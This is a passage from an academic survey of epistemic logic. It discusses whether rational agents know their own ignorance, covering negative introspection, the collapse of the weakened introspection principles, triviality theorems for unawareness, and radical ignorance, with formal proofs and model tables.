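The agents in the last two sections lack negative introspection because they overlook what they could learn from silence, or because they have not worked out their own preferences. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could be fully rational. Those who think she could not usually argue that a rational person's beliefs are open to her in a way that the weather and other people's beliefs are not. Caie calls axiom 4 positive transparency and axiom 5 negative transparency. Arguments for positive transparency are much easier to find.

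### Are a rational agent's beliefs open to her?

Sydney Shoemaker asked whether someone could be *self-blind*. A self-blind person would be as intelligent and rational as anyone else and would understand what belief is, but could learn about his own beliefs only in the way he learns about other people's. *Rationalism* (2015), an MIT seminar handout, sets out the argument using a supposedly self-blind man called George. Because George is rational, he sees, as another MIT handout explains, that it is improper to affirm something while denying that one believes it. He will therefore avoid saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", which might otherwise reveal his self-blindness, and will talk and act just like someone who knows his own beliefs. Shoemaker concludes that it is absurd to call him self-blind.

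One objection is that if George can do as well as a normal person using only evidence that anyone could have, perhaps normal people rely on such evidence too. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, argues that even if self-blindness is impossible, Shoemaker's explanation of why it is impossible does not follow.

That explanation, in *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), is that in a rational person who has the concept of belief, believing something is part of believing that one believes it. Shoemaker applies this only to "available" beliefs, those that a person is ready to assent to, reason from and act on. On this view, nobody can be wrong in thinking that she believes something, and anyone who seems to be wrong in this way actually has contradictory beliefs. But a self-deceived person can still think that she lacks a belief that she has.

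Shoemaker accepts axiom 4 for available beliefs, accepts 4c (BBp → Bp), and allows exceptions to 5c (B¬Bp → ¬Bp). Baumann also defends 4c, using Moore's paradox. These claims do not imply axiom 5. When a belief is absent, there is no first-order belief for a second-order belief to contain. To get from 4c to axiom 5, we must also assume that the agent has a view on whether she believes p, so that either BBp or B¬Bp is true. If she does not believe p, 4c excludes BBp, which leaves B¬Bp. The assumption that she has a view is plausible when someone has just asked her whether she believes p, but not for propositions she has never considered.

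Smithies's account in *Belief and Self-Knowledge* might extend to the absence of belief. Smithies argues that being in pain gives you a reason to believe that you are in pain, and that beliefs work the same way. When you are not in pain, Smithies says, your reason to believe that you aren't is your total mental state, which excludes pain. The absence of pain alone is not enough, because a laptop is not in pain but has no reason to believe that it isn't. If we extend this to belief, someone who does not believe p has a reason to believe that she doesn't, whether or not she uses it.

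Smithies also appeals to the intuition that a demon could deceive you about the outside world without making you irrational, but could not deceive you about your own beliefs without making you so. Brie Gertler, in The Brains Blog's *Book Symposium* (2021), objects that Smithies's later account depends on a special conception of belief. The account therefore does not settle whether people can generally know their beliefs in the more usual sense.

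### "For all I know, I know it"

Suppose someone asks Beth whether it is raining, and she declines to take a stand. A friend concludes that she doesn't know. Beth protests that she never said that, and adds that for all she knows, she knows that it is raining. San, in *KK, Knowledge, Knowability*, uses an exchange like this to show how odd the last remark is. If people should assert only what they know, we could explain the oddness by supposing that nobody who is ignorant about p can know that, for all she knows, she knows p. Writing M for ¬K¬ ("for all she knows"), this gives:

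¬Kp → MK¬Kp

This is weaker than negative introspection for knowledge, since it requires only that, for all she knows, she knows of her ignorance. It still fails in the ozone model. When the ozone layer is intact, the agent does not know that it is disintegrating. But in both states she considers possible, for all she knows, she knows that it is disintegrating. She therefore knows that this is so, and could correctly say what Beth said.

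San thinks such arguments are far from decisive, since the remark may sound wrong for other reasons. Perhaps it sounds wrong because Beth has just considered whether she knows that it is raining, while the scientists never ask themselves the corresponding question. The oddness may only show that people who do ask soon stop being like the scientists.

### Shared ignorance and the bomb squad

San also argues from cases of coordination. The members of a bomb squad sit at separate terminals. If they all enter the right code, they disarm the bomb, and if they all enter the same wrong code, the terminals shut down briefly. If only some of them enter a code, or they enter different ones, the bomb explodes. Headquarters sends everyone a code on the open channel and then retracts it as unreliable.

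If the retraction also goes out on the open channel, everyone waits. If headquarters instead sends it to each member privately, each assumes that she received the retraction by mistake and that the others still trust the code, so she enters the code too, and the terminals shut down. Nobody knows the right code in either case. The difference seems to be that only the open retraction makes their ignorance common knowledge.

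That is possible only if each member can know that she doesn't know the code. If you and I are in the same position and I don't know it, neither do you. If I can know that I don't know it, you can know that about me too, and we can build further levels in the same way.

This supports negative introspection less than it seems to, because each member learns from the retraction that she doesn't know the code. Negative introspection is supposed to hold without any such message.

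Lederman, in *Uncommon Knowledge*, also argues that people can coordinate without common knowledge. Two generals will win if both attack at dawn but lose if only one does, and their only messenger has to cross the enemy camp. On the usual analysis they can never attack, however many messages get through, because whoever sent the last one cannot be sure that it arrived. Lederman finds it absurd that generals who had exchanged seventeen messages would still not attack.

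### Lacking justification

Smithies (2012), in *Moore's Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification*, defends a version of negative introspection for justification. On this version, if an agent lacks justification to believe p, she has justification to believe that she lacks it. In symbols, this is ¬Jp → J¬Jp, where Jp means that she has justification to believe p. A person can have justification for a belief she has never formed, so the principle does not require her to have beliefs about everything she has never thought of.

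1. For every proposition, the agent has justification for exactly one of three attitudes: believing it, disbelieving it, or treating it as an open question.
2. Suppose she lacks justification to believe p, and also lacks justification to believe that she lacks it.
3. Then she has justification to disbelieve p or treat it as open, and she has justification to believe Jp or treat Jp as open.
4. That gives four possible combinations of attitudes. In one of them she thinks "I have justification to believe p, but it is an open question whether p".
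5. All four are irrational, and nobody has justification for an irrational combination. So the supposition in step 2 is false.

The two combinations in which she believes Jp resemble Moore's sentences, but those in which she treats Jp as open are less clearly irrational. A juror who is undecided about whether a defendant is guilty may also be unsure whether the evidence is strong enough to justify believing that he is. This seems a sensible response to a borderline case, though Smithies considers the combination unstable. It is the combination that an opponent of the principle has in mind.

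Step 5 is also open to doubt. Smithies describes someone who has good reason to think that her team will lose, but recognises that she can't bring herself to believe it. She has justification to believe "my team will lose and I don't believe that it will". But if she came to believe the first half, she would lose her justification for the second. Smithies accepts this example but denies that the four combinations work in the same way. Unreasonable doubts about whether she has justification for a belief can make it unreasonable for her to hold it as she does, but they don't remove the justification.

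If Smithies is right, axiom 5 holds for an agent who believes exactly what she has justification to believe, and who believes this about herself. When she does not believe p, she lacks justification to believe it. She therefore has justification to believe that she lacks this justification, so she believes that she lacks it and infers that she does not believe p.

### The deceived agent

The usual case against negative introspection for knowledge begins with someone who is badly deceived. In the good case, as Williamson, in *Knowledge First*, describes it, a person has hands and knows that she has them. In the bad case she is a brain in a vat and only appears to herself to know this. Everything seems the same to her in both cases. Let d be the claim that she is in the bad case. San's version of the argument has two premises:

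- d → ¬Kd. In the bad case, she does not know that she is in it.
- K(¬d → K¬d). She knows that if she is in the good case, she knows that she is.

Now suppose that she is in the bad case.

1. Since d is true, she does not know ¬d.
2. By the second premise, she knows that if she does not know ¬d, then d is true. So if she knew that she did not know ¬d, she could infer d and would know it.
3. By the first premise, she does not know d. So she does not know that she does not know ¬d. ∎

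This has the same structure as the ozone model, with the good case as the state where the scientists find gamma rays. A sceptic can avoid the conclusion by denying the second premise and holding that even someone in the good case does not know she is in it. Each case is then possible from the other, and the two form a single cell of a partition. Keeping negative introspection for knowledge in this way means giving up much ordinary knowledge.

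The argument does not carry over to belief. We can add a belief relation to the same model on which she considers only the good case possible, whichever case she is in. In the bad case she then falsely believes that she is not deceived and that she knows this. But she is right about what she believes. Her beliefs satisfy KD45, although her knowledge violates negative introspection.

An argument against axiom 5 would need a case in which an agent is deceived about her own mind. In *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, Barnett discusses someone who believes that her mother loves her, while one psychologist after another tells her that she doesn't really believe it. We need the reverse case, in which she does not believe it but the psychologists assure her that deep down she does. It seems reasonable for her to suspend judgement about whether she believes it, and axiom 5 fails if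 she does so.

Smithies would answer that no outside evidence can defeat the reason that her own mental state gives her. Barnett denies that rationality requires self-knowledge, but he thinks such cases prove little against it, because they cause the same trouble for logic. If logicians falsely told her that q does not follow from p, perhaps she should not believe q even though she believes p. A defender of KD45 can therefore say that its ideal agent is immune to misleading psychologists, just as she is to misleading logicians. This is a fair defence of KD45 as an idealisation, but it does not justify KD45 as a rule for everyone.

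### Heights that are too close to tell apart

Another argument, which Williamson made influential, concerns the limits of how finely people can discriminate. Suppose a tree is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 units tall, and an observer cannot tell apart heights that differ by one unit. Whatever the tree's height, she considers that height and its neighbours possible. Let p be the claim that the tree is not 5 units tall.

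| Height | Considers possible | p | Kp | KKp | K¬Kp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | true | true | true | false |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | true | true | false | false |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | true | false | false | false |
| 5 | 4, 5 | false | false | false | true |

Positive introspection fails at height 3. She knows p there, because p is true at 2, 3 and 4, the heights she considers possible. But at 4 she would not know p, so at 3 she does not know that she knows it. Negative introspection fails at height 4. She does not know p there, because she considers 5 possible and p is false at 5. But she also considers 3 possible, where she would know p, so she does not know that she does not know p.

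The relation is reflexive and symmetric. It is not transitive, because 3 is related to 4 and 4 is related to 5, but 3 is not related to 5. It is also not Euclidean, because 4 is related to both 3 and 5, but 3 is not related to 5.

Suppose we insist on positive introspection for San anyway. Let the tree be 100 inches tall, and suppose she knows that it is not 102. She also knows the limits of her eyesight, so she knows that if she knows the tree is not n inches tall, then it is not n − 1 inches tall either. By positive introspection, she knows that she knows it is not 102, so she can infer that it is not 101. Repeating the reasoning, she comes to "know" that it is not 100, which is false.

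In a symmetric model, the two introspection axioms hold or fail together. As the argument about partitions in the first section showed, a symmetric and Euclidean relation is transitive. Conversely, a symmetric and transitive relation is Euclidean, because if w sees u and v, then u sees w by symmetry and therefore sees v by transitivity. Limited discrimination therefore gives no reason to drop axiom 5 alone, as KD4 does. The deceived agent is a better example for that purpose, because her knowledge satisfies positive introspection.

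This argument is also about knowledge. Poor eyesight limits what the observer can know, but she may still believe that the tree is exactly 3 units tall, and she may be right by luck. Barnett makes the same point about Williamson's general argument that people cannot always know their own mental states. In the problem cases, a person's belief about her own belief is true but too unreliable to be knowledge. It may still be the belief she ought to have, like the belief of someone who sees a real barn without realising that the area is full of fakes.

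For a version about belief, suppose the agent believes p when her confidence in it reaches some threshold, and that she cannot tell neighbouring levels of confidence apart. Just below the threshold she does not believe p, but as far as she can tell, she might. Axiom 5 fails if she suspends judgement about whether she believes p, but it holds in this case if she correctly guesses that she doesn't. The argument therefore needs the further premise that a rational agent forms no beliefs about what she cannot reliably judge.

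Hammond's remedy for the coffee drinker was to include in each state how sweet the coffee tastes to him. That does not help here, because the agent cannot tell her own states of mind apart.

### Why many people keep the principle for belief

San points out that even Hintikka and Robert Stalnaker, who defended positive introspection for knowledge, rejected negative introspection for it. The arguments above may explain why many logicians still accept it for belief. Someone's belief that she has hands seems to depend only on her mind, whereas her knowledge of it also depends on her hands. A false appearance can therefore deprive her of the knowledge without affecting her ability to tell what she believes.

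This answers the standard counterexample but gives no reason to accept axiom 5, since people cannot introspect everything in their minds. Smithies cites experiments in which a word flashes by too quickly for people to notice it. After "reason" is flashed, they are more likely to complete "rea-" as "reason" than as "reader", but they cannot tell by introspection that they registered the word. A defender of axiom 5 has to show that missing beliefs are easier to detect than this kind of registration. The best arguments for openness concern beliefs that a person is ready to assert and act on, but when she lacks a belief, she has nothing to assert.

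### Weakened principles and their collapse

A compromise may seem attractive. Perhaps an agent can fail to notice her own ignorance, but it is always at least possible for her to know about it. With ◇ for "it is possible that", San considers two weakened principles:

- Weak positive introspection: Kp → ◇KKp
- Weak negative introspection: ¬Kp → ◇K¬Kp

Together, the two weakened principles entail the full ones, although each looks modest. The proof assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, that K and ◇ obey the basic modal laws, and that the weakened principles hold as general laws. The first step is to show that q → KKMq is a theorem for every q. Let *a* be the sentence q ∧ ¬KKMq, and suppose that *a* is true.

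1. A true sentence is compatible with everything she knows, so M*a*.
2. M*a* means that she does not know ¬*a*. By weak negative introspection, ◇KM*a*.
3. Two applications of weak positive introspection give ◇◇◇KKKM*a*.
4. Since *a* is a conjunction, KKKM*a* implies both KKKMq and KKKM¬KKMq.
5. M¬KKMq is equivalent to ¬KKKMq. So the second formula in step 4 is equivalent to KKK¬KKKMq. Since whatever she knows is true, it implies ¬KKKMq, which contradicts the first.

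Step 3 would therefore make a contradiction possible, so *a* is false and q → KKMq is a theorem. The full principles follow:

6. KKMq implies KMq, so q → KMq. Putting ¬q for q and taking the contrapositive gives MKq → q.
7. Putting Kq for q in the theorem gives Kq → KKMKq. By step 6, KKMKq implies KKq. So Kq → KKq, which is positive introspection.
8. Putting ¬Kq for q in q → KMq gives ¬Kq → KM¬Kq. M¬Kq is equivalent to ¬KKq, which by step 7 implies ¬Kq. So ¬Kq → K¬Kq, which is negative introspection. ∎

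San compares this to Alonzo Church and Frederic Fitch's theorem that if every truth can be known, every truth is known. If p is true and the agent does not know it, then "p, and she does not know p" is a truth she cannot know. To know it, she would have to know p, which would make the second half false.

### What is left of the compromise

Each weak principle is harmless without the other. San shows this for weak negative introspection with an infinite row of worlds w₀, w₁, w₂, … At each world the agent considers only that world and the one before it possible, except at w₀, where she considers only w₀ possible. She is deceived everywhere but at w₀. At w₁ she does not know that she isn't deceived, and because she considers w₀ possible, she does not know that she lacks this knowledge. At w₂ she considers only w₁ and w₂ possible, so she does know that she lacks it. Weak negative introspection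 holds throughout this model, although full negative introspection fails at w₁. Positive introspection fails at w₂, where she knows that she is deceived but does not know that she knows it.

Anyone who accepts positive introspection for knowledge but rejects negative introspection must therefore also reject the weak negative principle. On that view, there is some ignorance that the agent cannot know about. In the two-state ozone model, for example, there is no state in which she knows that she doesn't know the ozone layer is disintegrating.

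Someone who rejects both full principles can keep one of the weak ones, but modified versions of the old arguments apply to those too. San proves that weak positive introspection is inconsistent with limited discrimination if the observer knows the limits of her eyesight, knows that she knows them, and so on for enough levels. For a 100-inch tree, about a hundred levels are enough.

Weak negative introspection is harder to refute, because a counterexample requires a deception that its victim could not possibly discover. Even a brain in a vat could learn of its situation by divine revelation. But San reports a simple counterexample for the case where ◇ means "for all she knows", as in the principle that Beth's remark suggested. Suppose the deceived agent knows that she does not believe she is deceived. Then she knows that she does not know she is deceived. But if she knew that she did not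 know ¬d, she could infer that she was deceived. So she can rule out that she knows that she does not know ¬d, and the principle fails. The counterexample works only because she knows that she lacks a certain belief, so good introspection about belief helps to refute even a weakened principle about knowledge.

San also applies the result to introspection, treating it as a procedure that searches a person's memory and reports whether she knows p. If the procedure always gave a correct answer and she could always come to know what it reported, both weak principles would hold, and so would the full ones. For anyone who is not already fully introspective, then, the procedure must sometimes give no answer, a wrong answer, or one that she cannot come to know.

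San's proof relies at several steps on knowledge being true, and the collapse does not occur for belief. Let w see u and v, let u see only u and v see only v, and let every world be possible from every other. This model is serial and transitive, so axiom 4 and its weak version hold. The weak version of axiom 5 also holds. If the agent does not believe p at some world, then p is false at u or at v, and at whichever of the two p is false, she believes that she does not believe p. But axiom 5 itself fails at w. If p is true only at u, she does not believe p at w, but w sees u, where she does believe it.

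So for belief, one can consistently hold that a rational agent who lacks a belief could always believe that she lacks it, without requiring that she actually does. This compromise is stronger than KD4, because it excludes the two-state ozone model, but weaker than KD45.

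## Unawareness and ignorance of one's own ignorance

Someone having a house built may not know that city regulations forbid the driveway she has planned. If it has never occurred to her that such regulations might exist, it seems absurd to say she knows that she doesn't know about them. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, use this example to explain why economists hoped to model *unawareness* by dropping negative introspection. Unawareness differs from uncertainty because someone who is uncertain whether it will rain has at least thought of rain.

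Modica and Rustichini (1999), in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures*, use a definition that they first proposed in 1994. An agent is unaware of p if she does not know p and does not know that she does not know it:

Up = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp

An agent is aware of p, written Ap, if she either knows p or knows that she doesn't know it. On this definition, she is unaware of p exactly when negative introspection for knowledge fails at p, that is, when she doesn't know p and doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

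### Watson and the two intruders

Dekel and colleagues add a cat to the story of the silent dog. The dog would bark at a human intruder (state a), and the cat would howl at an intruding dog (state b). In state c there is no intruder and no noise. Watson understands the noises but draws no conclusion from silence, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}.

K and U can also apply to events. KE is the set of states where Watson knows E, ¬E is the set of states outside E, and Ω is the set of all states.

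| Event E | KE | K¬KE | UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {a} | {b} | {c} |
| {b} | {b} | {a} | {c} |
| {c} | ∅ | Ω | ∅ |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | ∅ | {c} |
| {a, c} | {a} | {b} | {c} |
| {b, c} | {b} | {a} | {c} |
| Ω | Ω | ∅ | ∅ |

At state a, Watson knows that there is a human intruder. At state b, he knows that the intruder is a dog, so he knows that he doesn't know there is a human intruder. At state c, he neither knows that there is a human intruder nor knows that he doesn't know it, so he is unaware of {a} only at c.

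Dekel and colleagues doubt that two levels of ignorance are enough for unawareness. At c, Watson doesn't know {a, b}, the event that there is an intruder of some kind, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. But this second level of ignorance is present in all three states, so he knows that he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. If unawareness requires ignorance at every level, he is still unaware of {a} at c, but not of {a, b}. For the same reason, the two-state ozone model contains no unawareness of this stricter kind.

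### Symmetry

Someone who has never thought of rain has presumably never thought of its absence either. *Symmetry* is the principle that an agent is unaware of p exactly when she is unaware of ¬p. Modica and Rustichini proved in 1994 that symmetry is equivalent to negative introspection. Tada (2024), in *AU Introspection and Symmetry under non-trivial unawareness*, lists what the result assumes besides their definition:

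- Necessitation: the agent knows whatever is true in every state, so KΩ = Ω.
- Monotonicity: if p entails q, then Kp entails Kq.
- Truth and positive introspection.

One direction is immediate, because an agent with negative introspection is aware of everything. We can prove the other direction in a few steps by combining lemmas that Tada collects.

1. The agent cannot know Up. If she did, then by monotonicity she would know ¬Kp, which would make her aware of p. But whatever she knows is true, so she would also be unaware of p.
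2. So ¬KUp is true in every state. By necessitation she knows it, and she is therefore aware of Up.
3. If she is aware of p, she knows that she is. Either she knows p or she knows ¬Kp, and by positive introspection she knows that she knows it.
4. Suppose she is unaware of p. She does not know Ap, because it is false. By step 3 and truth, ¬KAp is equivalent to Up, which she cannot know. So she does not know that she does not know Ap, and is unaware of it.
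5. She is therefore aware of Up but unaware of its negation, Ap, and symmetry fails. ∎

In the table's example, Watson is unaware of {a} at c and aware of it at a and b. At c he is therefore aware of {c}, the event that he is unaware of {a}, but unaware of {a, b}, the event that he is aware of {a}.

Modica and Rustichini keep symmetry and change the rules of inference. Under the usual rule of monotonicity, someone who knows p also knows "p or q", even if she has never heard of q. Their 1999 logic restricts this rule to pairs of sentences that contain the same basic sentences. The agent then reasons as in S5 about everything she is aware of, and her information forms a partition of the states as she would describe them.

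### The triviality theorem

Dekel and colleagues do not define unawareness in terms of knowledge. They let U be any operator on events that satisfies three axioms:

- *Plausibility*: Up → ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp. This is one half of Modica and Rustichini's definition.
- *KU introspection*: ¬KUp. An agent may know that there is something she is unaware of, but she cannot know what it is.
- *AU introspection*: Up → UUp. If she is unaware of p, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

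Together with necessitation, these axioms rule out unawareness altogether.

1. Suppose that the agent is unaware of p. By AU introspection, she is unaware of Up.
2. By plausibility, applied to Up, she does not know ¬KUp.
3. By KU introspection, ¬KUp is true in every state, so by necessitation she knows it. This contradicts step 2. ∎

The proof does not use truth, positive introspection or symmetry. Any possibility correspondence satisfies necessitation, because P(ω) is always a subset of Ω, so the theorem covers models with or without partitions. If we assume monotonicity instead of necessitation, the first two steps still show that an unaware agent does not know Ω, and since every event entails Ω, she knows no event.

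AU introspection is the axiom that fails in Watson's case. At c he is unaware of a human intruder but aware that he is unaware of one, which is hard to make sense of.

Chen, Ely and Luo (2012), in *Note on unawareness*, show that under mild conditions negative introspection is equivalent to KU and AU introspection together. If knowledge satisfies truth, monotonicity and necessitation, AU introspection alone is equivalent to negative introspection, because truth and monotonicity already guarantee KU introspection (Step 1 of the proof about symmetry). The equivalence holds for Modica and Rustichini's definition of unawareness, but plausibility alone is too weak for it. If we required only plausibility, we could stipulate that Watson is never unaware of anything, and AU introspection would then hold trivially although negative introspection still fails.

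Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two features of standard models. First, each sentence is either true or false in each state, even in the states that represent the agent's own view. Second, whether she knows or is aware of a sentence depends only on the set of states where it is true. They think the first is at least as natural to give up as the second, because a sentence she has never thought of should be neither true nor false in the states she imagines.

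### Giving up necessitation

Another option is to deny that an unaware agent knows Ω. Tada changes Watson's knowledge so that at c he knows nothing, not even Ω. He is then unaware of every event at c under Modica and Rustichini's definition. AU introspection and symmetry hold, but negative introspection fails. Tada proves that AU introspection and symmetry are equivalent even without necessitation.

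But Tada's proof also shows that this achieves little. When AU introspection holds, the agent is aware of an event exactly when she knows Ω, whichever event it is, so in each state she is aware of everything or of nothing. This doesn't fit the person planning a driveway, who is unaware of one regulation but knows plenty of other things.

Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, gives a reason why necessitation fails. Rathke argues that if the agent cannot conceive of a state, she cannot connect it with any set of possibilities, so her possibility set there is empty. On the usual definition of K, she would then know every event, since the empty set is a subset of each. Rathke therefore adds to the definition the requirement that P(ω) is not empty. In the example, P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = ∅ and P(d) = {a, b, c, d}, so the agent knows Ω everywhere except at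 c.

This does not produce partial unawareness either. At c she knows nothing and is unaware of everything. At d she knows Ω and, by Modica and Rustichini's definition, is unaware of {a}. But she is aware that she is unaware of {a}, so AU introspection fails at d, as it did for Watson. Rathke claims AU introspection only for unawareness of Ω, which occurs only at states like c.

Dekel and colleagues give an example of partial unawareness that satisfies their three axioms, but it violates both necessitation and monotonicity. At state c the agent knows {a, c} but not {a, b, c}, although she is aware of both. They reject such cases because anyone who is aware of p should at least know that p implies p. If we add that requirement, anyone who is unaware of anything is again unaware of everything.

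### Axioms that hold only at some states

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, keep necessitation but question the third step of the proof, which assumes that KU introspection is true in every state of the model. The arguments for KU introspection concern only the situations we want to describe, and a model may include other states only to specify what the agent knows or doesn't know. For example, to model rational people who doubt each other's rationality, we need states where they are irrational, even though we don't predict that they will be.

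They also argue that the axioms require such states. If the agent is unaware of p, then by AU introspection and plausibility she does not know ¬KUp. So KUp must be true in some state she considers possible, and KU introspection fails in that state.

In some models of awareness, each state comes with a division of all the states into cells, which represents the questions the agent attends to or can conceive of at that state. She is aware of an event there if every cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the event.

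| State | Considers possible | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} |

At state 1 the agent is unaware of {2}, because it splits the cell {2, 3, 4}. She is aware of {2} only at state 2, so the event that she is unaware of it is {1, 3, 4}. This event splits the same cell, so at state 1 she is also unaware of being unaware. Nor does she know {1, 3, 4} at state 1, because she considers state 2 possible. All three axioms therefore hold at state 1, and she is still aware of {1}. But at state 3 she considers only state 3 possible, so she knows {1, 3, 4}, that is, she knows she is unaware of {2}. This doesn't matter if only state 1 represents a real situation.

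The drawback is that at state 1 the agent does not know a principle that is true of her, since for all she knows, she knows precisely what she is unaware of. This seems acceptable if the axioms describe people who need not have a theory of their own awareness, but less so if they describe an ideal agent who is supposed to know that she is ideal.

Fritz and Lederman prove their own triviality result, which requires its axioms to hold at only one state. Suppose symmetry holds there and anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts. If the agent is aware of some event E, she is also aware of Ω, because E is the same event as E ∩ Ω. By symmetry, she is aware of ∅. Since ∅ is the same event as ∅ ∩ F for any event F, she is aware of every event.

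Whether this matters depends on what awareness is. If it is the ability to process a sentence, the principle about conjunctions is plausible, and standard models are probably inadequate. Fritz and Lederman reject the principle both for attention and for the ability to conceive of something. Suppose a detective is attending to whether a dog barked, but not to whether Holmes is smoking. "The dog barked" is logically equivalent to "the dog barked, and if Holmes is smoking, the dog barked". If attention is directed at events, the two sentences describe the same event, and the detective can attend to it without thinking about whether Holmes is smoking.

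They also doubt plausibility when awareness means attention. You probably knew a minute ago that there are more than four stars, even though you were not attending to how many there are.

### A separate space for each vocabulary

In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) drop the assumption that every sentence is true or false in every state. Their model has several state spaces, ordered by how much each space's vocabulary can describe. Suppose a firm may face a lawsuit and may have made a valuable innovation. States in one space specify whether there is a lawsuit and whether there is an innovation, states in a second specify only the former, states in a third only the latter, and states in a fourth neither. Each state in a richer space has a projection in each poorer space that omits whatever the poorer vocabulary cannot express.

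The event that there is an innovation contains every state, in any space, that is described as having one. Its negation contains the states described as having none. States in the lawsuit-only space belong to neither event, so negation is no longer the same as the complement.

An agent's possibility set may lie in a poorer space than the actual state. Suppose there is both a lawsuit and an innovation. The firm's owner considers possible only states from the lawsuit space, so he is unaware of the innovation, while a potential buyer is unaware of the lawsuit because she considers possible only states from the innovation space. Heifetz and colleagues use this example to show that people who are unaware can engage in speculative trade even if their knowledge is true and positively introspective.

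Their model satisfies Modica and Rustichini's definition, symmetry, and versions of the three axioms. The triviality proof fails at its last step because ¬KUp is true in exactly the states whose vocabulary can express p, rather than in every state. The agent always knows the event containing all states in all spaces, but she knows the smaller event ¬KUp exactly when she is aware of p.

Negative introspection survives in a restricted form:

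¬Kp ∧ A¬Kp → K¬Kp

If the agent does not know p and is aware of not knowing it, she knows that she does not know it. Axiom 5 therefore fails only for what she is unaware of. Modica and Rustichini's earlier model used a separate subjective space for a single agent. The larger collection of spaces lets one agent wonder whether another is unaware of something.

These spaces complicate the logic of events. An event no longer always entails its disjunction with another event, because the disjunction may need a richer vocabulary.

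### Partial states and a weaker plausibility axiom

Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects to the definition itself. Suppose an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but it is losing money and hiding this by fraud. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he does. So he is unaware of the firm's profitability by Modica and Rustichini's definition, even though he may think about it constantly. The brain in a vat from the last section would likewise be unaware of having hands.

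Overconfidence also involves ignorance of one's own ignorance, which seems decisive against defining unawareness that way. Holliday therefore represents awareness separately from knowledge and belief.

A state in Holliday's model may leave questions open, and other states refine it by settling more of them. In the example of Watson and the dog, state m leaves open whether the dog barks. Two states refine m: b, where the dog barks, and n, where it doesn't. At b Watson is aware of all three states, but at m and n he is aware only of m. He is aware of an event if, for every state he is aware of, he is also aware of its least specific refinements that settle the event as true and of those that settle it as false. At n he is aware of m but not of b or n, so he is unaware of the barking. To be aware of this unawareness, he would also need to be aware of b and n, so he is unaware of it too, as AU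 introspection requires.

Knowledge requires awareness in this model. Watson is unaware of the barking only at n, where he is also unaware of that unawareness, so he can never know it. KU introspection therefore holds. Necessitation also holds, but the plausibility axiom fails. Because Watson can never know that he is unaware of the barking, the event that he does not know of this unawareness is Ω. He knows Ω at n, although he does not realize that it can be described in this way.

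Holliday compares plausibility to the mistake of thinking that a student who is aware of a number must be aware of every other number from which one could calculate it. The weakened axiom, *nontrivial plausibility*, makes an exception for events that the agent can never know:

- Up → ¬Kp
- If ¬Kp is not true in every state, then Up → ¬K¬Kp.

The triviality proof applies the plausibility axiom to Up, the event that the agent is unaware of p. KU introspection implies that nobody can know Up, and the weaker axiom makes an exception for events that nobody can know, so the proof fails at step 2. This exception is not ad hoc if the objects of awareness are events. It would be wrong if they were sentences, since anyone who understands the sentence "I don't know that I am unaware of the barking" has barking in mind.

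### Radical ignorance

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at something to overrate how good they are at it. Fan (2024), in *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance*, studies a notion of *radical ignorance* that logicians introduced to express this. An agent is radically ignorant about p if she knows neither p nor ¬p and is wrong about which is true:

(¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p) ∧ ((Bp ∧ ¬p) ∨ (B¬p ∧ p))

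The first half is redundant if she knows only truths, believes everything she knows, and has consistent beliefs. Suppose she believes p and p is false. Then she does not know p. She does not know ¬p either, because she would then believe both p and ¬p, and her beliefs would be inconsistent.

The original paper claimed this simplification for a logic in which belief satisfies axiom 4 but not D. Fan points out that D is needed. Without it, an agent could know ¬p and believe both p and ¬p, and she would wrongly count as radically ignorant under the short formula. The corrected logic of belief is KD4.

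However, the definition of radical ignorance does not require dropping axiom 5. Suppose there are two worlds, w and u, and p is true only at u. At both worlds, the agent's knowledge rules out neither world, but her beliefs rule out w. Her knowledge satisfies S5 and her belief satisfies KD45. At w she falsely believes p and is radically ignorant about it, although she knows that she does not know it. Radical ignorance is therefore a kind of error, and it does not require ignorance of one's ignorance.

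The axioms of KD4 do explain why a radically ignorant agent cannot recognise her condition. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) call p ∧ B¬p *disbelieving ignorance*. This is also the commissive Moore sentence for p, so radical ignorance is the disjunction of that sentence and the corresponding one for ¬p. Some disjunctions of Moore sentences are believable, as the example of the prize behind two doors showed, but this one is not.

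1. Suppose that at w the agent believes she is radically ignorant about p. Then she is radically ignorant at every world that w sees, and by D there is at least one, x.
2. Suppose that at x she believes p and p is false. The other case is similar.
3. Let x see y. Then p is true at y. By axiom 4, w also sees y, so she is radically ignorant there, and must believe ¬p.
4. Let y see z. Then p is false at z. But by axiom 4, x sees z, so p is true at z, which is a contradiction. ∎

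This explains only part of the Dunning–Kruger effect. The agent cannot believe that she is wrong about this particular p, but neither can a careful person. An overconfident person also believes that she knows p, which the definition does not require.

### Why deleting axiom 5 is not enough

Modica and Rustichini leave open what happens if we define unawareness by belief instead of knowledge, as ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬Bp. A KD4 agent is unaware of p in this sense exactly where axiom 5 fails. The formula is an omissive Moore sentence about ¬Bp ("I don't believe p, and I don't believe that I don't"). KD4 excludes belief in it, and so does the weaker K5c. The agent therefore never believes that she is unaware of p, and by necessitation she believes that she lacks this belief. By the same definition, she is then always aware of the proposition that she is unaware of p. So AU introspection fails in KD4 at every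 world where axiom 5 fails, even though KD4 allows false beliefs.

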